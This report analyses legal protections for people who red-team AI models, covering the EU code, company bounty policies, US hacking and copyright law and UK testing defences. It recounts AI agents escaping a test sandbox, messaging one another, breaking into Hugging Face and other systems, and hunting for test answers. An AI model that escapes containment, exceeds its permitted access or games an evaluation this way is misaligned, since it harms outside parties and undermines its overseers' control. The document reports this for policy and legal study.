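The strongest commitments so far are in a code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies sign the code voluntarily and can then use it to show that they meet their legal obligations. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

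The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the final text. Companies must give "an adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to three things after a model's release:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question
- the model's written reasoning, if available
- the version with the fewest safeguards against that risk, along with its reasoning if available

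A company can skip this if its model poses no more of the risk in question than a model that has already passed a safety assessment. Otherwise, it must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It can use their results only to assess and reduce risk, and it can't train models on their tests without their permission.

Access to a version with few safeguards is more than an ordinary tester could expect under the 2024 proposal. It lets evaluators find out what a model can do, rather than only whether it refuses. The team's undressing test checks the safeguards, however, so it needs the finished product.

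Companies also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for testing or publishing, which covers both lawsuits and account bans. Evaluators must meet five conditions:

1. They don't deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission.
2. They don't deliberately misuse confidential user data, and they delete any they come across as soon as the law allows.
3. They don't deliberately use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety.
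4. They don't use their findings to threaten anyone.
5. They follow the company's published procedure for reporting flaws.

That procedure can't let a company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. That is roughly six weeks, half the usual period in the 2024 proposal, and may be too short for a flaw that is hard to repair. The protein-screening team needed ten months to develop tests and fixes with its partners. A case like that would probably need the exception for findings that would "materially increase" the risk.

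The conditions describe conduct, and the text doesn't give the company sole discretion to judge it. But the measure is less complete than the technical safe harbour because it has no appeals procedure for an evaluator who believes a company has retaliated.

A bigger limitation is that the promise may protect only evaluators the company has selected for access, which is the most natural reading of "the independent external evaluators". The chapter defines "independent external" more broadly, to cover any person who doesn't depend on the company and is free from its control. A tester with an ordinary account could argue that the promise covers them too, but relying on that reading would be risky.

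The type of risk also matters. Every company that follows the chapter must assess four types: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Research on AI persuasion could count as research on harmful manipulation, but the promise wouldn't excuse deceiving forum users as the Zurich team did.

Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery appear only in the code's longer list of examples, which companies draw on when they look for other systemic risks. To count as systemic, a risk also has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Making sexual deepfakes doesn't obviously qualify, because much simpler software can do it. A company could therefore sign the code and reasonably conclude that it has promised nothing to people who test for such images.

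### Company policies in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to testers. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

Outside the code, companies still treat a tester who makes a model produce something harmful quite differently from one who finds a security flaw. The table is current as of late 2026, except for entries marked with an earlier year.

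| Company | Harmful-output testing | Who decides | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks excluded from the public safety bounty, but private campaigns cover some harms | OpenAI chooses the campaigns and reviews applications | Signed |
| Anthropic | Excluded from the security bounty, with a separate programme for some jailbreaks | Anthropic, at its sole discretion | Signed |
| Google | Security bounty but no safe harbour in the 2024 comparison | No safe harbour to apply in 2024 | Signed |
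| Meta | Safe harbour for security and privacy flaws only in 2024 | Meta, at its sole discretion in 2024 | Refused |
| xAI | Getting round safeguards forbidden without permission | xAI, in advance | Signed |

OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March. It mainly covers problems such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's own information, and ways to evade account bans, so it seems to offer only part of what Longpre and colleagues wanted. Jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, are out of scope, though OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy. OpenAI also invites researchers to apply for private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks.

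If a finding is "out of scope" for a bounty, OpenAI won't pay for it, but that doesn't mean the company will punish the person who made it. Payment and legal protection are easy to confuse because companies often cover both in the same document. In 2024, OpenAI explicitly promised safe harbour for research on "model issues", even though most such research earned no reward. The March 2026 announcement covers only what the company will accept and reward, so testers can't learn from it whether OpenAI might close their accounts.

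Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes red teaming and problems with what its models write. The company welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, but this invitation includes no promise to protect the people who send them. Anthropic's bounty rules, published on HackerOne in May 2026, also exclude jailbreaks and harmful content.

Anthropic's rules still give it "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester is acting in good faith, more than two years after Longpre and colleagues criticised that wording. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if testers follow the rules, and that later policy changes won't affect flaws they have already reported. Both promises help testers predict what will happen. But the sole discretion is hard to reconcile with HackerOne's own advice that a company shouldn't make this decision alone.

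Anthropic also asks security testers not to tell anyone about a flaw until it gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for doing so. Evaluators under the EU code can normally publish after 30 business days. Anthropic therefore gives selected evaluators a firmer right to publish than people who report flaws through its bounty.

Anthropic has a separate programme for jailbreaks that pays up to $35,000 for a new method that works across many harmful questions. Researchers have to apply, and the company decides which results count. The programme tests one set of Anthropic's filters, so it doesn't help researchers investigating other behaviour, such as whether Claude will write a harassing message about a real person. Anthropic also has a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks, but only those that reveal information about biological threats.

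xAI has the simplest rule. It used to tell users of its Grok chatbot not to get round safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team or had the company's "official blessing", as xAI's earlier policy put it. The current policy, under the name SpaceXSI, requires "official written consent" instead. Written consent is easier to prove than a blessing, but an independent tester still has to ask the company being tested, which can say no.

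The rule against bypassing safeguards may not cover a tester who simply asks for a harmful picture and receives it, because the tester hasn't clearly bypassed anything. Such tests are also the most worrying for the public, because they show what a person with no special skill can do. Other parts of the policy or the law may still forbid these tests.

### Open access and chosen testers

The 2024 proposal would protect anyone who follows the rules, but most companies prefer to choose their testers. OpenAI vets and commissions a network of outside red teamers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. Testers also have to apply to join OpenAI's private campaigns and Anthropic's jailbreak programme.

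The Canadian government's voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI, which Longpre and colleagues cite, commits developers to third-party audits before release. An auditor under contract with the company doesn't need a safe harbour for work the contract covers.

Choosing testers lets a company safely show a vetted team an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards removed, which it could hardly offer to the public. The company and the testers can also agree in advance how many harmful outputs the test needs and what will happen to them. When those outputs could help somebody build a weapon, choosing testers is probably the only sensible way to test a model's most dangerous abilities.

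The main disadvantage is that the company influences which questions auditors ask. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be less thorough, even if nobody tells them to be. The EU code tries to prevent this by requiring evaluators to be financially independent of the company, so a firm that earned most of its income from that company would not qualify.

Testers chosen by the company may also miss problems that the company hasn't thought of. Longpre and colleagues list several weaknesses that outside researchers found after release, including safeguards that failed in less widely spoken languages, which a small team of English-speaking auditors could easily overlook. Open access would let a Zulu speaker test the model without first convincing the company that the question is worth studying.

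A company could combine approaches by giving auditors the unprotected model and letting everyone else test the public version under published conditions. The company would give up little secrecy, since these other testers would see only what customers can already see. Auditors could also check whether the company had treated those testers fairly, which currently seems to be nobody's job.

### Misusers who claim to be researchers

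Under the proposal in the Knight First Amendment Institute's post, testers are protected only if they obey the law and the disclosure rules, which people can check afterwards. A man who made deepfakes of an ex-girlfriend and reported nothing would not be protected, even if he claimed to be testing the generator.

This works well for the promise not to sue. Misusers gain little from that promise, because an AI company's lawsuit is rarely what stops them, and the police and the woman in the pictures can still take action against them. A misuser might try to pass as a researcher by sending in a report as soon as the company noticed him. But the company has a record of every request, and a late report wouldn't make it look like research if he made 50 pictures of the same woman after the first had already shown the flaw.

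The objection is stronger against the promise not to close accounts. A company can restore an account later, but it can't undo the harm from images that a misuser made while it was deciding whether to believe him. For sexual images, it seems better to suspend the account first and hear the appeal quickly. An honest tester might lose a few weeks, but that is much less serious than what the depicted person could suffer. For offensive text that depicts nobody, the company could reasonably leave a registered tester's account open while it checks.

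Registration and delegated access make impersonation harder, since an impostor would have to fool a university as well as the company. They are less useful against bad research by real researchers. The Minnesota and Zurich teams would both have passed an affiliation check. An organisation that hands out API keys should therefore review the test plan as well as the person's credentials, and could limit the number of harmful outputs for each key. The company's systems could enforce that limit automatically, and it would also reduce the damage from a stolen key.

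Longpre and colleagues accept that others may weigh these risks differently and that the trade-off needs more empirical study. Companies could provide much of the evidence by publishing how many suspended users had claimed to be researchers and how many of those claims were true. These figures would make it much easier to tell whether impostors are a serious problem or mainly a convenient reason to keep critics out.

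## US hacking and copyright law, and the 2026 test that reached Hugging Face

An AI company that hasn't promised to leave testers alone can close their accounts, and two federal statutes might also let it sue them and let prosecutors charge them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Congress wrote both long before chatbots had safeguards to bypass, so it is often unclear how they apply to harmful-output testing.

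In July 2026 the CFAA became a worry for AI companies too, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers during a safety test.

### When prompting might count as hacking

The CFAA offence most relevant to outside testers is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information by doing so. Separate offences cover damaging a computer. A company can also sue under the Act, but it typically has to show losses of at least $5,000. A test that produces a few offensive paragraphs is unlikely to cause losses that large unless the company includes what it spent investigating the test.

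Researchers used to fear that breaking a website's terms of service was enough to violate US hacking law. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that testing in a way the terms forbid could count as exceeding authorised access. Federal appeals courts disagreed about this, so the risk depended on where the case was heard.

Two rulings reduced the legal risk to researchers. One was Sandvig v. Barr (2020), in which professors planned to create fake job-seeker profiles on hiring websites to test whether the sites' software discriminated, although the sites' terms banned false profiles. A federal trial court in Washington ruled that breaking those terms would not, by itself, be a crime under the CFAA. The professors' plan closely resembles a bias test of a chatbot, but other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

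They do have to follow Van Buren v. United States (2021). A Georgia police officer took money to look up a licence plate in an official database, using a valid password for an improper purpose. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and held that the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are entitled to see.

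A team with a paid account on an image generator seems to have authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) quotes a summary by the legal scholars Park and Albert, in which researchers don't violate the CFAA if everything they access is public or they have valid credentials for it. However, the paper treats attacks on AI models as an open question. The Supreme Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized or whether a contract can too. An AI safeguard is also a kind of technical barrier, so the company could argue that its filter put nude images off limits and that the team got past the filter by rewording its request.

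That argument is stronger for some tests than for others. A tester who gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's files has obtained stored information that the company had put off limits. A deepfake doesn't exist until the tester asks for it, so it would be odd to say the tester took it from a closed part of the computer. Still, Longpre and colleagues warn that developers could use the CFAA to sue researchers for using a model in unintended ways, and even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend against.

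Testers take a bigger risk if they return after a ban. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. A tester who opens a second account after a suspension is in a similar position, even if their use of the first account was lawful.

### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

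In May 2022 the US Justice Department published a non-prosecution policy, under which federal prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person has to meet three conditions:

- They access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith.
- They work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
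- They use what they learn mainly to improve the security or safety of that type of device or online service, or of the people who use it.

Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify. The department also announced that it would not charge people merely for breaking a website's terms, such as by creating fictional accounts on hiring sites. Researchers who repeat the Sandvig experiment are therefore unlikely to face federal charges.

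Researchers who test for harmful outputs can usually meet the second and third conditions if they plan carefully. The first is harder to meet, because a chatbot that recommends better jobs to men than to women may still be secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says existing protections may not cover tests for synthetic intimate imagery, discrimination or toxic text, because such tests are not necessarily a "security" or "safety" activity.

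A tester could reply that a safeguard is vulnerable, in the ordinary sense of the word, if users can bypass it with prompts. That argument is reasonable for a jailbreak, but not for a racist answer to an innocent request. HackerOne's standard promise covers both cases, but only at companies that adopt it.

Testers also can't enforce the policy. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* quotes the department's statement that nobody may rely on the policy to create a legal right, so a defendant can't have a case dismissed because a prosecutor ignored it. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, points out that the department could also change the policy at any time.

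The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own hacking laws, such as California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). Like any non-prosecution policy, it doesn't stop private companies from suing. It also doesn't cover other federal crimes, so some people have proposed a similar policy for CSAM testing.

### The 2024 request for a copyright exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses from Section 1201's ban on breaking technical locks. An exemption already exists for good-faith security research, but it doesn't protect researchers from liability under other laws, including the CFAA.

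In the round that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research, which includes tests for bias and harmful outputs. A group of academics supported them, as did the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that works on legal protection for security researchers. As part of their evidence, supporters cited the same obstacles that Longpre and colleagues describe, such as account suspensions. The Justice Department and some members of Congress also wrote to the Copyright Office to support specific protection for AI research.

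The Librarian acknowledged the value of red teaming but refused the request. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, part of the reason was that section 1201 doesn't forbid the most common methods in the first place. The Copyright Office considered three of them:

- wording prompts so as to get past a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension
- getting round limits on how quickly a user can send requests

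The office also found that most of the problems researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption would not have solved them. If Midjourney suspends an artist's account, for example, an exemption from copyright law doesn't oblige it to restore the account.

The refusal therefore helps testers in one respect. If a company threatens to sue a tester under section 1201 merely for rewording a request, the tester can cite the Copyright Office's reading of the law. But a court could disagree with that reading, and it applies only to testers who use no other methods than these. A researcher who breaks a model's encryption to test it for bias probably violates section 1201, because the existing exemption covers only security research.

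The two statutes can treat the same act differently, so a tester has to check both.

| What the tester does | CFAA | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords a forbidden request from a valid account | Probably lawful, but unsettled | Lawful, in the Copyright Office's view |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Risky, because the company has withdrawn permission | Lawful, in the Copyright Office's view |
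| Breaks a model's encryption to find a security flaw | Depends on whose computer holds the model | Exempt if the research meets the conditions |
| Breaks a model's encryption to test it for bias | Depends on whose computer holds the model | Probably unlawful |

Petitions for the next round closed on 24 August 2026, and comments on renewing existing exemptions were due by 28 September. Renewal would preserve the exemption for security research but would not extend it to bias or harmful content. People who want that extension need evidence that section 1201 itself prevents useful research. This is harder to show since the 2024 ruling, because they can no longer cite ordinary prompting as an example.

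### Authorised tests in state AI laws

States have begun to regulate the most advanced AI models, and their laws could affect testers indirectly. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, published by the researcher-protection project disclose.io, examined ten bills in seven states. Four of them, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, are now law. They require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, which usually include cyberattacks. They do not make researchers liable for anything, but they also lack a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an AI model.

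Connecticut's law is the most helpful because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised, or exceeds authorisation, and that impairs data or a computer system. If a bank hires someone to attack its network with the help of an AI model, the test is not a cyberattack under this definition, and the model's developer has no duty to plan for it. But the developer can still mistake the tester for a criminal and block their requests.

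Disclose.io worries that the other laws will give developers another reason to block any request that looks like hacking, though it admits this is an inference. California's law and several similar ones concern only disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and ordinary tests don't cause harm on that scale. Developers also blocked such requests before these laws existed. Even so, the blocks can stop legitimate work, as Hugging Face discovered while investigating the break-in of July 2026.

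### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its own models could exploit security flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It was not trying to test Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI deliberately left off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, because it is hard to measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI kept them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with a limited connection for installing software.

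The agents got out through that connection and searched for the answers to the test. In its first account, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to a combination of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one. Its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the break-in to the unreleased model and describes several earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports another warning, from 27 June.

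| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, but staff on call decided not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's security team began an investigation |
| 8 July | OpenAI finished rebuilding the affected system, and agents regained access to the internet |
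| 11–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI noticed unusual activity and traced the break-in to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepted that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions, but safeguards on the commercial AI models it first tried blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used a freely downloadable model instead.

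OpenAI later added that its agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset on Hugging Face. It said they had also broken into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and used four accounts on other services. OpenAI had an interest in how it described these events, but its version agrees with Hugging Face's on the main ones. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated the models' behaviour.

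A better test plan might have reduced the risk, judging by OpenAI's figures. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to one another during the incident. A reviewer could have asked what OpenAI expected to learn by letting agents work on them for so long. OpenAI was right to include these tasks, because a model that solved one would have shown a new and possibly dangerous ability. But it could have limited the effort on each task and stopped the whole test when an agent first reached the internet.

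Other developers have made similar mistakes. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic found the break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to check its own records. Two of the three organisations had not noticed them.

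### Whether a company "accesses" a computer that its agent breaks into

Hugging Face had not authorised anyone to enter its internal systems, but it is less clear who legally counts as having entered them. The CFAA applies to a person or company that intentionally accesses a computer, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face.

A federal appeals court addressed a related question on 4 August, in Amazon v. Perplexity. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The browser runs on the user's computer and sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the court found Amazon unlikely to succeed under either the CFAA or California's CDAFA. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's,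 and under the CFAA only a person can access a computer, however advanced the tool, and here that person was the user.

The ruling, which seems helpful to AI companies, fits OpenAI's case poorly because no customer stood between OpenAI and its agents. OpenAI started the test and ran the agents on its own research systems, so if the user of a tool is the one who accesses the computer, that user would most naturally be OpenAI. It helps OpenAI that its staff wanted the agents to stay in the sandbox, whereas Perplexity's users wanted to visit Amazon. The court limited its decision to Perplexity's assistant and left other kinds of claim open.

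Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish argue in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that a company could still be liable for recklessness. One part of the CFAA covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". The lawyers suggest that a company is arguably reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards, asks it to exploit security flaws and leaves it connected to outside networks.

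This shows why the damage might have been reckless, but the offence also requires intentional access. The precedents the lawyers cite don't remove that problem. In United States v. Morris (1991), a student released a program that spread across university and military computers and did more damage than he intended. In Bowen v. Porsche (2021), a carmaker sent customers' cars a software update that allegedly harmed them. The student meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant its update to reach the cars, so only the damage was unintended. OpenAI did not mean its agents to enter Hugging Face.

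The earlier warnings weaken OpenAI's position. A company running such a test for the first time can say it expected the sandbox to hold. But by July, some OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet, and the company resumed testing anyway. A prosecutor could argue that it deliberately ignored what would probably happen next. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' messages or understand their importance. A court would then have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's.

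### Good faith when a test harms an outsider

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He is probably right, but the lack of malicious intent would give OpenAI only limited protection.

The Justice Department's 2022 policy fits the incident badly because it covers people who access a computer solely to find or fix security flaws. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's computers to find test answers, and any flaws they discovered were a means to that end. OpenAI could argue that the whole test was meant to improve security and included precautions against harm. A sympathetic prosecutor might accept this, but it stretches the policy well beyond a researcher who examines a system and reports its flaws to the owner.

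Good faith also can't replace the owner's permission. OpenAI can authorise an attack on its own network, but not on Hugging Face's. The Minnesota researchers who sent flawed patches to Linux similarly lacked permission, but they acted deliberately. OpenAI did so by accident, which makes it less blameworthy but doesn't reduce the harm to the people affected.

Hugging Face might have a simpler claim for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. Good intentions are not a defence to such a claim. The evidence would include the warnings of May and June and the decisions to keep an outside connection and to resume testing after the outage. A commentary in Lawfare criticised OpenAI for presenting the incident as something other than negligence.

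Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes strict liability, under which whoever carries out a dangerous activity must pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. US courts already apply this rule to some highly dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. It would be fairer to outsiders, who gain nothing directly from the test and can't inspect its safeguards. But courts normally reserve it for dangers that reasonable care can't remove. If OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by disconnecting the test from every outside network, negligence seems the better fit. Strict liability would be easier to justify if capable models kept escaping from well-designed sandboxes.

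Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards before acting on it, along with the risks, the containment measures and who approved them. They consider such a record a good defence against a charge of recklessness. But it would also help an outsider who sues, because it would show which warnings the company had received. The company would benefit most if somebody independent of the test reviewed the plan and had the power to stop it.

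### The lawsuit against OpenAI and the government response

The first reported lawsuit came from a third party, the non-profit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to computers and from unfair business practices that threaten serious public harm. LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's hacking law by disabling safeguards and giving agents tasks that they could not solve as intended.

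LASST relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026. It prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). This removes the most obvious defence, but the hacking claim still requires proof that OpenAI acted "knowingly". LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew or deliberately avoided knowing.

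LASST also has to explain why it can sue over a break-in at another company. It argues that it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. That connection is weak compared with Hugging Face's, and a court could dismiss the case without deciding whether OpenAI broke the law. The Perplexity ruling is a limited obstacle because a state court doesn't have to follow a federal court's reading of California law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

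Prosecutors have reasons to look at the case too. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June telling the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order changes enforcement priorities but not what the Act forbids, so prosecutors would still need to prove intent. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all material related to the incident, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). This is usually an early step in deciding whether to investigate and doesn't mean charges will follow.

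Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers to report incidents, keep the records needed to investigate them, and be able to shut a model down immediately. A kill switch would have done little to help Hugging Face, because OpenAI could already stop its tests but didn't realise it needed to.

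The reporting requirement is more promising. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the break-in to argue for better rules on sharing information. A duty to report harm suffered by outsiders would have come too late, because OpenAI learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. To prevent a similar incident, the duty would have to begin when an agent first escapes from its sandbox, even if no outsider has been harmed. OpenAI would then have had to report what its staff saw in May, about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

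## The United Kingdom's defence for authorised testers

Possessing child sexual abuse material is a serious crime even if an ordinary request to a system produced it, whereas hacking and copyright law mostly concern how a tester gets an output. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers authorise particular testers, who would then have a defence to criminal charges. The power took effect in June 2026, but ministers do not appear to have used it by early December, so no tester can rely on the defence yet.

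### Why testers could not make the images

UK law forbids creating or possessing CSAM, including realistic images of children who don't exist. A developer that tests whether its own model refuses to produce such an image may therefore commit a crime if the model produces one. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy", according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

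In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, says the law prevented developers and child-protection organisations from testing models directly. Most companies therefore used indirect methods, which the institute calls imperfect. It calls the material illegal "in all contexts", which is slightly too strong, because the law already gives Ofcom and the intelligence agencies some defences. The UK government is more careful in its memorandum, which describes companies as either blocked from testing or facing "significant legal risk". The difference hardly matters to a developer, since few lawyers would advise a client to make the images and then defend doing so in court.

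The government announced the defence alongside new figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) reports that the IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-made material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, which is possible because each report refers to a web page that can hold one image or many. But the most severe category grew from 41% to 56% of the material. IWF (2026) found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

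These figures show that the problem is serious, but they don't include which models produced the images. We therefore can't tell from them how many images testing before release would have prevented.

### What counts as testing, and which crimes the defence could cover

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create defences for people they authorise to carry out "technology testing activities". These are activities in the course of testing technology, or in connection with it, for either of two purposes:

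- to investigate whether someone may have made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, or to help create it
- to test whether anyone could use the technology to do so

The first purpose applies to a suspicious model that a charity finds online. The second applies to an ordinary image generator whose developer never intended abuse. The words "in connection with" are useful because testers also have to store, label and delete what a model produces. The definition isn't limited to AI, so ministers wouldn't need a new Act to cover other technologies.

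An earlier version of the Bill allowed tests only for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) explained that the government was extending the permitted tests to cover extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images (NCII) and other material related to child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming. The defence could therefore cover tests of chatbots as well as image generators.

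"Prohibited material" means anything that could involve one of the offences listed in section 112. The table summarises the list for England and Wales.

| Material | Acts the defence could cover |
|---|---|
| CSAM | Making, distributing or possessing indecent images of children; making, possessing or supplying an image generator for abuse; possessing a manual on child abuse |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing extreme images; possessing or publishing pornography that shows strangulation or suffocation |
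| NCII | Creating or requesting a sexual deepfake of an adult; sharing an intimate image |
| Other obscene or indecent material | Publishing an obscene article; sending indecent messages over a public network |

The list omits two offences that the Act also creates: possessing pornography that shows sex between relatives, and possessing pornography in which someone is or pretends to be under 16. It also omits the offence of making or supplying tools for sexual deepfakes of adults. The Northern Irish list contains no offence specifically about intimate images of adults, and the Scottish list covers sharing such images but not creating them. Ministers can add offences by regulation.

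It is also unclear whether the defence would cover a tester whose model refuses every request, because section 112 doesn't mention attempts. A court would probably not convict an authorised tester of attempting something the tester had a defence for doing. Settling the point in the regulations would still be sensible, since every request is only an attempt when a model's safeguards work.

The defence applies only to these crimes, so a charity would still need an AI company's permission to test a model that runs on the company's computers. A British authorisation also gives no protection under US law, which matters because many models run on American computers.

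### The offence of possessing an image generator

Offenders often start with an ordinary model and train it further on abuse images or on photographs of one child. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* cites an anonymous web page, found by the IWF, with links to models that could depict 128 named victims. Before the Act, UK law banned the images but not the models.

Section 72 closes that gap for England and Wales by creating an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing, such as a program, data file or online service, made or adapted for creating abuse images of children. Other sections do the same for Scotland and Northern Ireland. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence had not come into force by August 2026.

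The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The wording mostly supports this, because a general-purpose image generator is not made or adapted for creating abuse images. Safety researchers have more reason to worry. A team that retrains a model to test how easily its safeguards can be removed has arguably adapted it for creating abuse images, and a team that downloads an offender's model to study it certainly possesses one. Suriyakumar and colleagues got the CSAM examples for their study of add-on files through authorised bodies. A British team repeating the study independently would need a defence once the offence takes effect.

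Section 72 has its own defences, including one for a person who received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, and another for anyone who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A researcher could plausibly argue that testing a generator helps prevent crime, but would have to prove it at trial, and this defence wouldn't cover any images the generator made. According to the factsheet, the testing defence is the way for "relevant organisations" to hold generators and examine what they can do.

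If an organisation commits the offence with the consent of a director or senior manager, that person is also guilty. The head of a charity could therefore face prosecution for approving an unauthorised test, even if other staff carried it out.

### The power, the regulations and the authorisation

Three things have to happen before any tester has a defence. Announcements of the scheme in November 2025 could easily give the mistaken impression that charities would be free to test as soon as the Bill passed.

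| Legal step | What it does | Who controls it | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act | Gives ministers the power to create the defence | Parliament | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Regulations | Create the defence and the rules for using it | Ministers, with the approval of both Houses | None appear to exist |
| Authorisation | Lets a particular tester use the defence | Ministers alone | None appear to exist |

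Section 111 would not currently protect a charity that made an abuse image to test a model, regardless of what ministers have announced. The Act allows ministers to make regulations but doesn't require them to, and it sets no deadline.

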